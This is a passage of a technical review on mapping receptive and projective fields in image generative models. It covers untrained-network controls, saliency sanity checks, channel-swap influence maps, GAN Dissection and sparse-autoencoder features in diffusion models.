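| 43 to 506 pixels | 0.016 | 0.99 |
| 123 to 506 pixels | 0.019 | 1.04 |
| 251 to 506 pixels | 0.028 | 0.67 |
| 59 to 187 pixels | 0.017 | 1.21 |
| 7 to 59 pixels | 0.033 | 0.84 |

The expression results fit the prediction, since using only the layers with the largest fields nearly doubled the error. The pose results fit less well, because layers with fields of at most 59 pixels should have failed but had the second-lowest pose error. He et al. explain that the faces in these images were torn and stretched but still matched the requested pose according to the automatic detector. Their example images support this explanation, which also means that the pose error cannot confirm the prediction.

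### Latents without a grid

Some newer autoencoders compress an image into a short list of tokens instead of a grid, so no token is tied to a particular patch of the image. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) maps each token's projective field by setting the token to zero and measuring the change in the reconstruction. In a model with 32 tokens, most tokens affected a compact blob, but one affected the whole image. In a model with 16 tokens, most affected a horizontal stripe.

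*Patch-Derived or Register Tokens?* (2026) replaces one token at a time with a random entry from the model's codebook, its fixed list of possible token values. Tokens that came from particular patches tended to have local effects. Some of the earliest tokens had broader effects when the model was trained with nested dropout, which makes it reconstruct images from only the first few tokens.

### What the average latent of a region carries

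All these maps show the effect of one position or token. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Why Flat Drafts Stay Flat*, found that the average of the latents over a whole region has an effect of its own. They wanted to explain why surfaces often stay flat when people give an image generator a rough draft made of flat colour blocks and ask for a photograph.

Gu and colleagues made drafts by filling each region of a photograph with its average colour. This kept the average colour the same but shifted the average latent, because the encoder is nonlinear and its average output also depends on the variation between pixels. For example, if an encoder squared each pixel, pixels of 0.4 and 0.6 would give an average output of 0.26, while two pixels of 0.5 would give 0.25. In FLUX.1, 78% of the shift's energy lay along a single direction shared across images.

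They then swapped the two parts of the latents, each region's average and the variation around it, between the draft and the photograph. They ran FLUX.1 on 300 images with the same prompts and noise, and scored texture on a scale where 1 matched the original photograph. The score was 0.12 with the draft's averages and the photograph's variation, and 1.31 with the photograph's averages and the draft's variation. The corresponding scores for Qwen-Image, another generator, were 0.11 and 0.95 on 100 images. Random changes of the same size did not restore texture, and changing only the averages of objects mainly affected those objects.

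Decoding the shifted latents directly produced little fine texture. The diffusion network adds the texture during generation, so measuring the projective field through the decoder alone would miss most of this effect.

The texture score measures only the amount of fine variation, including artefacts. With the editing method FlowEdit, correcting the averages alone raised the score from 0.08 to 0.50, but a classifier labelled only 26% of the results as photographs. Adding faint noise to the draft before encoding, which changes both the averages and the variation, gave a similar texture score, and the classifier labelled 79% of those results as photographs.

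The finding also affects masking experiments, because even filling a patch with its average colour removes the fine variation and so shifts the region's average latent. A receptive-field map made with that fill will partly show how the encoder responds to flat colour.

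## Do fields that grow with depth show learning or architecture?

Many generative models arrange their latent factors in levels. Maps of these models often show factors at the bottom changing a small patch of the picture and factors at the top changing all of it. A designer can build this growth into the wiring before training starts, so the growth alone doesn't show that the model has learned parts and wholes. In the two models below, the wiring accounts for most of the growth, and the pattern inside each field is better evidence of learning.

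### A model of handwritten digits built from blocks

Friston and colleagues mapped projective fields in a renormalising generative model. The name comes from the renormalisation group, a physics method for replacing many small-scale variables with fewer large-scale ones. Each factor in the model has a discrete set of possible states, and its state sets the probabilities for the states of several factors below it.

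The researchers enlarged images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to 32 by 32 pixels. They then built the model from 13 examples of each digit:

1. Divide the image into blocks of about 4 by 4 pixels. Describe each block as a mixture of a few basic patterns, with the strength of each pattern rounded to one of seven values.
2. Join the blocks into groups of four neighbours. Give each group a factor, and store every distinct combination that occurs in the training images as one of its states.
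3. Keep joining groups in fours until one factor covers the whole image.
4. Add a top factor with ten states, one for each digit.

The result has four levels. Level 1 has 16 factors, each covering a square about 8 pixels wide. Level 2 has one factor for each quarter of the image, level 3 has one for the whole image, and level 4 holds the digit's identity.

To map a field, Friston and colleagues generated a baseline image with every factor in its first state. They then switched one factor to another state and subtracted the baseline from the new image. Switching a factor at level 1 or 2 changed only part of the image, while switching one at level 3 or 4 produced changes throughout it.

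They found these fields remarkably similar to those in the visual system, where early areas have small, simple fields and later areas have larger, more complex ones. They call the model's specialisation "an emergent property".

### What the blocks guarantee

In this model, every factor below the top has exactly one parent, and the factors at each level divide the image between them. A level-1 factor can therefore change only its own small square, whatever the training images contain. If you filled the model's tables with random patterns, the maps would show the same nested squares. So the field sizes are not evidence that the model learned them from digits, though "emergent" is a fair word if it means that nobody specified each field separately.

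The level-3 fields cover the whole image because the level-3 factor has 130 states, one for each stored training image. Switching its state replaces one handwritten digit with another, so the map is the difference between two digits.

Subtracting a baseline can also make a field look more like a receptive field from the visual cortex. Suppose a patch has a vertical stroke in column 3 under the baseline state and in column 4 under another state. Subtracting the first from the second leaves a bright stripe next to a dark one, which looks like the field of an edge detector even though the model has only stored two strokes.

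The model did learn the basic patterns within each block from the images, as well as which patterns occur together. Blocks near the border needed fewer patterns than blocks in the centre, because the borders of the images hardly varied. This is probably because MNIST digits sit in the middle of the picture, though Friston and colleagues compare it to the difference between central and peripheral vision.

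A different version of the method could also learn which pixels belong together. *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues, 2026) describes a general routine that measures how much information each pair of variables shares and groups the most strongly related variables. If that routine formed compact groups without being given the pixels' positions, the compactness would reflect structure in the images. The fields would grow from level to level whatever the images contained, because each new group merges groups from the level below.

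The nested squares show only the projective fields. Zaghw and colleagues explain that inference also passes predictions from parent to child, as in Csikor and colleagues' VAE. A level-1 factor with a projective field 8 pixels wide may therefore have a receptive field that covers the whole image.

### RG-Flow and its causal cones

RG-Flow, the reversible network that Hu and colleagues trained on faces, also has a hierarchy based on the renormalisation group. Its latents are continuous, and its blocks overlap.

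To turn an image into latents, each level applies two layers of small reversible networks, each handling a patch of 4 by 4 values. The first layer reduces the correlations between neighbouring values. The second layer, whose patches are offset by half a patch, sets aside three quarters of its output as latents and passes the rest to the next level. This halves the width of the image at each level, until the last level turns everything that remains into latents. The network generates an image by running in reverse.

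Hu and colleagues define a latent's "generation causal cone" as the region it can affect, which is an architectural projective field. The "inference causal cone" of a pixel contains all the latents that the pixel can affect. On the lowest level, a latent's patch is 4 pixels wide, and the offset layer spreads its effect to 8. For latents on higher levels, each level the signal passes down through doubles the width and adds 4, giving 20 and then 44 pixels. The training images were 32 pixels wide, so latents from level 2 upwards can affect essentially the whole picture.

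Within these cones, the researchers measured how strongly each latent l changes each pixel i:

Fₗ(i) = average over z of Σ_c |∂G_{i,c}(z)/∂zₗ|

Here G is the generator, c runs over the three colour channels, and the average is over codes drawn from the prior. The table compares the cones with the maps for CelebA faces:

| Level | Latents | Width of generation cone | Typical fields in the trained model |
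| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,304 | 8 pixels | Small dots |
| 1 | 576 | 20 pixels | An eye, an eyebrow or a mouth |
| 2 | 144 | Whole image | A pair of eyebrows or a facial expression |
| 3 | 48 | Whole image | Whole image |

The architecture forced the fields at levels 0 and 1 to be small. Level 2 is more informative because a latent there could have changed the whole picture, but some changed mainly the two eyebrows. Unequal numbers of paths through the network could produce one central blob, but they would not produce a separate spot on each eyebrow. The shape of these fields is therefore better evidence of learning than their size.

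The dataset helped make these shapes visible. Hu and colleagues used a version of CelebA with aligned faces, so eyebrows are in nearly the same place in every picture. If the faces had been in varying positions, averaging would have blurred the shapes.

Many latents had no clear role. Most had only a weak effect on the picture, and the researchers concentrated on those with an average field strength above 1. At level 3, 30 latents had visible effects, and the researchers could name six of these: gender, emotion, light direction, head angle, hair colour and skin colour. When they trained RG-Flow on pictures of chairs, they struggled to find top-level latents with a clear meaning.

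The wiring gives each latent the same maximum field in the encoder and the decoder, because every block mixes all its inputs in either direction. The effective fields can still differ unless the columns of the decoder's Jacobian are orthogonal, the same condition as in the three-pixel model. Hu and colleagues mapped only the decoder's fields.

### Same network, different data

Hu and colleagues also trained RG-Flow on two synthetic datasets, each with 100,000 images of 16 coloured ovals in a rough grid. Colour is the global property in the first dataset, where all the ovals in an image have nearly the same colour but point in different directions. Direction is the global property in the second, where the ovals in an image share a direction but have different colours.

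In the first dataset, changing a high-level latent changed the colour of the whole image, and changing a low-level latent rotated a single oval. In the second dataset, the high-level latent rotated all the ovals and the low-level latent recoloured one. The cones were the same for both datasets, so the difference must come from the data. Training determined which property each level controlled, while the architecture limited how much of the image a low-level latent could affect.

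### Same data, different network

Real NVP is also a reversible network with latents at several scales. It uses the same kind of steps but is not restricted to small patches. Hu and colleagues trained it on CelebA and found no low-level fields that matched meaningful parts of a face.

Real NVP modelled CelebA faces better than RG-Flow on two measures. It needed fewer bits per pixel value to encode the images (3.36 against 3.47) and had a lower Fréchet inception distance (11.1 against 31.3). A network can therefore learn faces well by these measures without developing fields shaped like facial features. RG-Flow's local wiring probably did much to produce the fields of that kind found in its model.

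The researchers tested the inference cone by hiding a 10-by-10-pixel square and adjusting latents to fill it in. RG-Flow restored the square using only the cone's latents, about 1,200 of 3,072. Real NVP failed with the same number of randomly chosen latents but succeeded with all of them. Random choice is a weak comparison, since the Real NVP latents that respond most to the hidden square might have done better.

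RG-Flow's prior may also have contributed, though it cannot change the cones. Hu and colleagues used a Laplacian distribution, a sparse prior that, unlike a Gaussian, discourages the network from mixing latents arbitrarily. On the synthetic data, replacing the Laplacian with a Gaussian raised the Fréchet inception distance from 1.16 to 7.42 in the first set and from 2.61 to 7.16 in the second. The Laplacian prior therefore gave more realistic samples, but this does not show that it made individual fields more compact or meaningful. Testing that would require comparing the maps of two RG-Flows that differ only in their priors.

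### What an untrained network looks like

The most direct control is to repeat the mapping procedure on the same network with random weights. Any pattern that appears in the maps of both the trained and the random network does not require training.

Luo and colleagues worked out what field to expect from a stack of convolutions. In a simple example, two layers sit above a row of pixels, and each layer combines pairs of neighbouring values. The first layer has random weights a and b, and the second has c and d. The derivatives of a top unit with respect to the three pixels below it are ac, ad + bc and bd. If the weights are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, these derivatives average to zero over many random networks, but their squares average to 1, 2 and 1. These are the numbers of paths from each pixel to the top unit, and also the derivatives when every weight equals one.

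Even with random weights, a convolutional network produces a smooth central field, on average, that widens with depth. In Luo and colleagues' experiments without training, the field's width grew roughly as the number of layers to the power 0.56, close to the predicted square root. Replacing 3 of 15 layers with ones that step two pixels at a time made the field much larger, also without training.

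Networks with fields of similar width can behave very differently. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) compares a network with uniform filters, which spreads a pixel's influence smoothly like diffusion, with a very wide network at random initialisation. The random network's outputs for two different inputs are nearly uncorrelated, however similar the inputs are. Training moves networks towards the smooth behaviour of the uniform-filter network.

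Studies outside image generation show how much a comparison with an untrained network can change a conclusion. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) tested whether a trained network's internal values could predict the properties of 32,054 molecules. For drug-likeness, the score was 0.586 for the trained network and 0.581 for an untrained copy, so training added almost nothing to the score. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found a clearer effect of training in language models. It searched for 175 features and found none in the untrained versions of two models and 11 in the untrained version of a third, although the broad pattern of internal activity was present without training. Similarly, the sizes of image fields may come from the architecture and their contents from training.

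Comparing against one random network is not enough, because its maps depend on the particular random weights it was given. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing a finding against randomised networks as a formal null hypothesis. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses in a dead salmon that was shown photographs of people. The paper also recommends re-randomising one block, to test whether a finding depends on what that block learned, and examining partly trained copies of the network, to see when the finding appeared.

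An untrained copy may differ from the trained network in more than its learned weights. Some networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales values using averages collected during training. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) notes that these layers do nothing in its untrained network because no averages have accumulated. This rescaling could cause part of the difference between the trained and untrained networks' maps.

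### The randomisation tests for saliency maps

Researchers first used this kind of control widely for saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influenced a classifier's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a classifier's weights with random ones in 17 stages, working back from the output to the image. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map even when the whole network was random.

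With two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird in the test photograph remained visible after several stages, but the positive and negative values no longer matched those in the original map. Someone who looked only at absolute values could have missed the change.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they memorised more than 95% of the training set. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in an MNIST image, though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

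They also showed how a random network can trace an object's outline. Their example network has one layer, which applies a random 3 by 3 filter, sets negative outputs to zero and adds up the results. A pixel's gradient depends on which of the nine nearby outputs are positive. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform region and changes at an edge, so the gradient map shows edges.

These tests were meant to check the mapping method, whereas a control for latent fields tests a claim about the model. If a map stays the same when the weights are randomised, the method may be insensitive to the weights, or the architecture may produce the same dependence in the trained and randomised networks. The second explanation is much more likely for a Jacobian column or a direct swap of latent values, because these maps measure how the network responds.

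Later papers criticised the tests in ways that also matter for field maps:

- Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that trained and random networks may both highlight the digit if it is the only object in the picture. They trained networks to detect whether half of a digit was missing, or to classify one of two objects shown together. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks.
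- Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that a map made of pure noise scores extremely well, because it never resembles the original. They also note that randomising from the output downwards leaves the early layers intact at first. If those layers ignore a patch of grass, the rest of the network must ignore it too.
- Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that methods that multiply the map by the input copy the picture's structure into the result, whatever the weights.

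A control for latent fields should therefore randomise every layer between the latents and the pixels, and keep the signs in at least some of the maps. It also needs data, such as the two sets of ovals, where learned and unlearned fields should look different.

### Shuffling the pixels

The tests with shuffled labels don't transfer directly to a generative model trained without labels, but you can shuffle the pixels instead. You can apply the same random rearrangement of pixel positions to every training image, train the model again on the scrambled images and map its fields. The scrambling removes the usual relation between neighbouring pixels.

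A fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so the rearrangement doesn't affect what it can learn. Its fields would look scattered in the scrambled image and become compact again once you undo the rearrangement. In Friston and colleagues' digit model, the fields would stay compact in the scrambled image because the blocks impose that shape. Csikor and colleagues' VAE is fully connected, so its small first-level fields must be compact because of the images and the training objective.

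A more destructive shuffle randomly exchanges values between images, separately for each pixel position. Each pixel keeps the same set of brightness values across the dataset, but all relationships between pixels disappear. If a model trained on this data still has large fields at the top and small ones at the bottom, its architecture is the likely cause.

### Does a resemblance to visual cortex show learning?

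Friston and colleagues' comparison with the visual system also needs an untrained baseline, because untrained networks somewhat resemble early visual cortex. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) tested how well various networks predict neural responses in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Networks with ordinary supervised training did only modestly better than networks with random weights, and hand-designed filters did substantially better than the learned models.

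Training may even reduce a network's resemblance to early visual cortex. Leutenegger (2026), in *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment*, compared networks with brain scans of three people who viewed 720 pictures of objects. One pass through the training data lowered the match with V1 by 25% to 90%, depending on the learning rule. The match with a later area that responds to objects tended to rise slightly.

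*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* suggests that image size can produce such a gap. Its untrained network matched V1 better than the trained one on images 224 pixels wide, but the trained network had learned from images only 32 pixels wide. At 32 pixels, the two networks' correlations with V1 were both very weak and practically equal, at 0.046 and 0.045.

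According to *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026), untrained convolutional networks already respond to oriented edges, have a hierarchy and preserve the layout of the visual field. Untrained transformers, whose wiring doesn't favour nearby pixels, have none of these properties. The properties are therefore much stronger evidence of learning when they appear in a trained transformer than when they appear in a network built from local blocks.

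## Can the maps show which parts of a model work together?

Maps can show which parts of a model act in the same place. To find out whether those parts also work together, a researcher has to change the whole group at once and look at the result. In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) mapped the channels inside several image generators, grouped channels with similar maps, and then transplanted each group from one generated picture into another.

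A channel is a grid of values inside a convolutional layer. The decoder computes its channels from the latent code and then builds the picture from them, so each channel has its own projective field. Besserve and colleagues looked at channels because latent values are usually drawn independently, while features such as skin colour and hair colour are related in real photographs. A model that gave each of these features its own independent latent wouldn't match the data, but two channels can be related because they can depend on the same latents.

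### Swapping channels between two pictures

The procedure for a set of channels E is:

1. Draw two random latent codes, z₁ and z₂, and decode both.
2. Record the values of the channels in E while decoding z₂.
3. Decode z₁ again, but overwrite the channels in E with the recorded values. The later layers then turn this mixture into a hybrid picture.
4. Subtract the first picture from the hybrid and take the absolute difference at each pixel.

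The influence map is the average over many pairs of codes:

IM(E) = average over z₁ and z₂ of |Y(z₁, with E taken from z₂) − Y(z₁)|

where Y is the generated picture. This is the replacement method from the earlier comparison of four ways to change a factor, applied to channels instead of latents.

### Sorting the maps into groups

To find groups, the researchers first made an influence map for each channel. They smoothed each map by averaging over a small sliding window, then set the pixels above the map's 75th percentile to 1 and the rest to 0. Stacking the results gives a table S with one row per channel and one column per pixel.

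They then applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones with no negative entries:

S ≈ WH

Each row of H is a template, such as a patch covering the hair. Each row of W lists how much of each template a channel's map contains, and the channel belongs to the group of the template with the largest weight. Because no entry in W or H is negative, templates cannot cancel each other out, which tends to produce recognisable parts. The researcher chooses the number of templates.

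The threshold discards a lot of information because it marks about a quarter of the pixels in every map, or about 1,024 pixels of a 64 by 64 image. A channel that strongly changes a 10 by 10 patch and faintly changes everything else would have about 1,024 marked pixels, most of them in the faintly changed area. A channel with almost no influence also counts as much as a powerful one.

A channel's map can also cover two regions, such as the hair and the face. W then gives the channel weight on both templates, but the last step assigns it to only one group. Besserve and colleagues found maps that spread over several groups' areas.

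### Three groups in a model of faces

In a β-VAE trained on CelebA, the method produced one group for the background, one for the face and one for the hair. Replacing one picture's face group with another's transferred the facial features and kept the original hair, without a visible seam.

To check the number of groups, the researchers split the maps at random into three parts. They ran the grouping once on parts 1 and 2 and once on parts 2 and 3, then compared the labels for part 2. With three groups, more than 90% of the labels agreed, and the matching templates had an average similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical. With four groups, agreement dropped considerably. Ordinary k-means clustering was less stable than the factorisation.

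All of these maps came from one trained network, so the test shows only that the groups don't depend much on which of its channels are included. A different network can divide the same faces differently. In a DCGAN, an early type of convolutional GAN, three groups again seemed best, but one combined the eyes and mouth with the top of the head. The second covered the rest of the face, and the third the sides of the picture, including hair and background. The hybrids still looked good, so a clean transplant doesn't require groups that match the parts a person would name.

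Aligned photographs help here, as they do with the eyebrow-shaped fields in RG-Flow. Maps from an untrained copy of the network would be a useful comparison, because the factorisation returns three templates for any table when set to produce three.

### Larger generators

BEGAN, a GAN that produces sharper faces, has more layers. Swapping a group of channels in one layer had little visible effect, so the researchers had to swap channels from the same group in two successive layers, the fifth and sixth. The second swap was probably needed to overwrite information about the first face that reaches the sixth layer through channels outside the group.

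BEGAN's training pictures were cropped tightly around the face, and its groups were different. One group transferred hair, another transferred the eye contours, nose and mouth, and the third transferred the eyelids and the shape of the face.

Besserve and colleagues measured the hybrids' realism with the Fréchet inception distance. The hybrids' distance from real photographs was 1.02 to 1.16 times that of BEGAN's ordinary pictures, depending on the group, so the swaps reduced realism only slightly on average.

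They also tried BigGAN, which generates pictures of many kinds of object. Here too, swaps over two successive layers worked better than swaps in one. Mixing a teddy bear with a koala produced one hybrid showing a teddy bear in a tree and another with a teddy's texture and a koala's colour. These are chosen examples, and the paper gives stability figures for the β-VAE's groups but not for BigGAN's.

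The hybrids can also test other networks. The researchers showed four image classifiers three randomly chosen hybrids that looked roughly like a teddy bear in a koala's surroundings. All four labelled the first hybrid a koala but split evenly on each of the other two, which suggests that the classifiers rely on the object and the background to different degrees.

### When the grouping has only one answer

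Besserve and colleagues prove that the factorisation finds the true groups in a simplified network with random weights. The network has K independent latents, each driving its own group of hidden units. Each group affects a fixed set of pixels, and the image is the sum of the groups' contributions.

The key assumption is that every group has at least one pixel that no other group affects. The paper's example is a picture with an object and a background, where the borders always belong to the background and the centre to the object. Under these conditions, the factorisation of the map table is unique, apart from the order and scale of the templates, and it recovers the groups.

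The three-pixel model meets the assumption, because only factor 1 affects pixel 1 and only factor 2 affects pixel 3. Adding a third factor that affects pixels 1 and 3 violates it. The maps are then (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), and every pixel belongs to two factors. One exact factorisation uses these three maps as templates, and another uses the three single pixels and writes each factor's map as a sum of two of them. The table gives no reason to prefer the first factorisation to the second.

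Groups that cover exactly the same area are even harder to tell apart. If one group of channels controls the colour of the skin and another controls its texture, both have the same map and the method merges them. The method would also separate two groups that always act together but in different places, such as those controlling an object and its reflection in a window.

### Interventions the model could have produced itself

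Besserve and colleagues call an intervention faithful if the original model could have produced each resulting picture from some latent code. An unfaithful intervention can make the decoder malfunction, just as a latent code outside the usual range can.

Using values from a real run doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Suppose a model has one latent z and two channels that both equal z, and each channel sets the brightness of one pixel. The two pixels in any picture the model generates are then equally bright. Combining one channel from a run with z = 1 and the other from a run with z = 3 gives the picture (1, 3), which the model can't generate, although both values are ordinary.

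Besserve and colleagues show that a swap is faithful if the swapped channels and the remaining channels depend on separate latents, because every value of one set can then occur with every value of the other. In most generators, the first layers mix all the latents, so this condition fails and researchers have to judge the results by eye. The Fréchet inception distance helps, but it compares whole collections of pictures, so it can miss a minority of impossible ones.

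Faithfulness alone doesn't identify a useful group either. In a network without connections that skip layers, swapping every channel in a layer is always faithful, because it reproduces the second picture. A researcher may also want an unfaithful swap, such as one that puts a teddy bear in a koala's tree, because it produces a picture the model would rarely or never draw on its own.

### Starting from labelled objects

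The influence-map method doesn't use labels, so a person has to look at each group and name it. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, start with names instead. They run a segmentation network, which labels each pixel of a generated picture as tree, door, sofa and so on, and look for channels (which they call units) that match the labels.

To compare a unit with a label, they enlarge its grid to the size of the picture, mark the places where its value exceeds a threshold, and calculate the intersection over union (IoU). This is the area both marked and labelled, divided by the area marked, labelled or both. One unit in a generator of dining rooms matched tables of varying colour, material and viewpoint with an IoU of 0.34. For two regions of equal size, about half of each would lie inside the other.

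This comparison shows where a unit is active, which isn't the same as its projective field. A unit could be active on every table without helping to draw one. Bau and colleagues therefore force units on and off. They set a group of units to zero, then to a fixed high value typical of the object, and measure the difference in how many pixels receive the object's label:

causal effect = average labelled area with the units on − average labelled area with them off

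GAN Dissection measures the causal effect of a group of units on an object and scales it by how common the object is. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, too many to test them all. The method instead gives each unit a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights by gradient steps to increase the causal effect, with a penalty on large weights to keep the group small.

Bau and colleagues switched off 20 of 512 units in a generator of conference rooms. This removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which 20 they chose. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned that a conference room must have chairs. Alternatively, more than 20 units may produce the tables and chairs. In a dining-room generator, 31 units in one layer matched tables or parts of tables.

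Switching units on showed that later layers also affect what the units produce. The researchers switched on 20 door units at a single position in pictures of churches. Doors appeared on buildings, especially where there was already a window or brickwork, and their size and style suited the wall. No door appeared when the position was in the sky or on a tree. The units' projective field therefore depends on what the rest of the network is generating.

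Bau and colleagues also found 20 units that caused visible faults. Switching them off reduced the Fréchet inception distance from 43.16 to 27.14 for pictures that activated these units strongly, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17.

The segmentation network can find only what it has labels for. One unit consistently responded to white bars at the top and bottom of pictures, but the network had no label for them. An influence map could have located the bars without one. People gave a consistent name to 201 of the 512 units in a living-room generator. The method confidently labelled 154 of those, and its label matched people's word for 104. Most of the other labels were close, such as "curtain" for "window".

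### Decoding a change and encoding it again

Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, look for related latents without comparing pixels at all. They replace one latent value, decode the new code, encode the resulting picture and check which latents have changed. If h(z) is the code after decoding and encoding, the response of latent k to a change in latent j is

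Mⱼₖ = √(½ × average of [hₖ(z with zⱼ replaced) − hₖ(z)]²)

The old and new values of zⱼ are independent draws with variance 1, so their squared difference averages 2. The factor of ½ makes Mⱼⱼ equal to 1 when the encoder recovers the latent perfectly. An unused latent has an Mⱼⱼ of about 0. The table of all these values is the latent response matrix.

A VAE might use two latents to represent an angle, with codes on a circle of radius 1 to avoid a sudden jump between 359 and 0 degrees. Changing the first latent of the code (0.8, 0.6) to 0 gives (0, 0.6), which lies inside the circle and corresponds to no angle. If the decoder outputs the image for the nearest valid code, (0, 1), the encoder returns (0, 1), so the second latent moves from 0.6 to 1 even though only the first was changed. Changing the second latent moves the first in the same way, so M₁₂ and M₂₁ are both clearly above zero and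 similar in size.

Leeb and colleagues describe the periodic variable as a hypothetical case, but they found two latents that share a property in a VAE trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes. Of the model's 24 latents, only 16 and 22 controlled the floor colour. When they plotted the codes of the training pictures along these two latents, they saw ten clusters, one for each floor colour.

The matrix can also show a one-way relation. Changing latent 20 affected latent 4, but not the reverse. Latent 20 mainly controlled an object's size, and latent 4 was correlated with size without controlling it. A standard score based on correlations still attributed part of the control over size to latent 4.

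Two latents can respond to each other without encoding one property together. In the three-pixel model, decoding and encoding turns the code (1, 0) into (0.625, 0.125), so M₁₂ and M₂₁ are both 0.125 although the two factors are independent. They respond because both affect pixel 2, and the encoder can't determine from noisy data which of them is responsible for its value. The response disappears as the assumed noise variance falls to zero. A plot like the one for floor colour can help distinguish latents that encode one property together from latents that only share pixels.

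The method needs an encoder that recognises the decoder's pictures. It also tests one latent at a time, so it can miss relations that involve combinations of latents. Leeb and colleagues worked mainly with synthetic pictures.

### Starting from a chosen region

A person editing a photograph has the reverse problem, since they know which region to change and need a latent direction that changes it. *StyleSpace Analysis*, for example, searches for style values whose gradient maps overlap a region such as the mouth.

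A more general search uses the decoder's Jacobian. Put its rows for pixels inside the region in J_R and the remaining rows in J_O, then find the direction v that maximises

‖J_R v‖² / ‖J_O v‖²

The best direction maximizes the squared change inside the region divided by the squared change outside it. Solving a standard eigenvalue problem finds this direction without trial and error. In practice, one adds a small constant to the denominator so that a direction that changes almost nothing can't get the highest ratio.

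Suppose the region is pixel 1 in the three-pixel model. Raising factor 1 by one unit changes the picture by (1, 1, 0), which gives a ratio of 1. Raising factor 1 by one unit and lowering factor 2 by half a unit changes it by (1, 0.5, −0.5), which gives a ratio of 2. No direction gives a higher ratio, so none changes pixel 1 alone. The second direction also changes pixel 3, which factor 1 does not affect. In a nonlinear decoder, the answer holds only near the starting code.

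Alternatively, developers can train the model so that chosen latents control chosen regions. A simple method is to change one group of latents at random during training and penalize any change outside that group's region. *LinkGAN* (2023) adds a penalty of this kind to GAN training, for either a fixed region or a category such as sky, and reports little loss of image quality.

If one latent alone determines the left half of a face, another alone determines the right half, and the model samples the two latents independently, then the two halves are independent too, however the model was trained. Such a model would often give a face one blue eye and one brown eye. To match the eyes, it needs a shared latent whose field covers both halves. Yang, Chen and Soatto (2020), in *Learning to Manipulate Individual Objects in an Image*, reduce the problem by training the model to divide pictures into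 regions that carry little information about one another, which tend to be separate objects.

Localised training also changes what a map can show. If the developers penalised every effect outside a region, a compact field is evidence that the penalty worked, not that the model learned the region on its own.

### Sparse features in diffusion models

Since 2024, much of the search for parts of image generators has moved to sparse autoencoders, which researchers also use on language models. Here, the sparse autoencoder learns from the internal activity of the generator. At each position in a layer's grid, it approximates the list of activity values h as a sum of learned directions:

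h ≈ s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ

Each direction f is called a feature, and its coefficient s measures how active the feature is. Training keeps most coefficients at zero. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the network learns only to reconstruct the activity, so it finds features that help with reconstruction. These may not be the features that matter most for the picture.

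The autoencoder processes each position separately and, as *SAeUron* (2025) explains, without information about where the position is. Each position corresponds to a patch of the picture, so plotting one feature's coefficient across the grid shows where the feature is active. Like the maps in *GAN Dissection*, this map doesn't show the feature's effects.

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, measured both for SDXL Turbo, a fast text-to-image model. They trained autoencoders with 5,120 features on four blocks of its network. To test a feature, they increased or decreased it in proportion to its own activity, so they changed nothing at positions where it was inactive. They then compared the change in pixel colours in the two areas. The table gives the results for their strongest decrease, where the largest possible change is 765:

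| Block | Change where the feature was active | Change where it was inactive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| down.2.1 | 148.2 | 116.0 |
| mid.0 | 69.2 | 32.2 |
| up.0.0 | 105.3 | 38.4 |
| up.0.1 | 125.0 | 26.8 |

The paper's caption gives the columns in the opposite order, but the text and the example edits support this reading. Features in down.2.1 changed the rest of the picture almost as much as their own area, so their activity maps are poor guides to their projective fields. The maps for up.0.1 are better guides, but still inexact. Later layers caused all the change in the inactive areas by spreading the edit.

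The blocks also seemed to have different roles. Surkov and colleagues suggest that down.2.1 sets the composition, up.0.0 adds details, and up.0.1 fills in colour, texture and style. When they tried to delete an object by removing its features, the object often reappeared somewhere else. The removed features had affected where the object went, but other parts of the network still caused it to be generated.

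Changing a feature also has different effects at different stages of generation. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, which turns noise into a picture over 50 steps. Using the features active at the first step, they could predict roughly where objects would appear, with an IoU of about 0.26. They then tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture by strengthening its features there and weakening them elsewhere. This worked when they changed the features in the early steps. When they did so in the middle steps, objects stayed where they were, and in one case a teacup in the chosen quarter turned into a book. Changes in the last steps affected only small details.

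Style features followed a different pattern. Changing them early altered the composition without producing the intended style, changing them in the middle altered the style, and changing them late affected only fine texture. But the researchers trained separate autoencoders for different steps and matched features between them by the similarity of their labels, so some of the difference between steps may come from imperfect matches.

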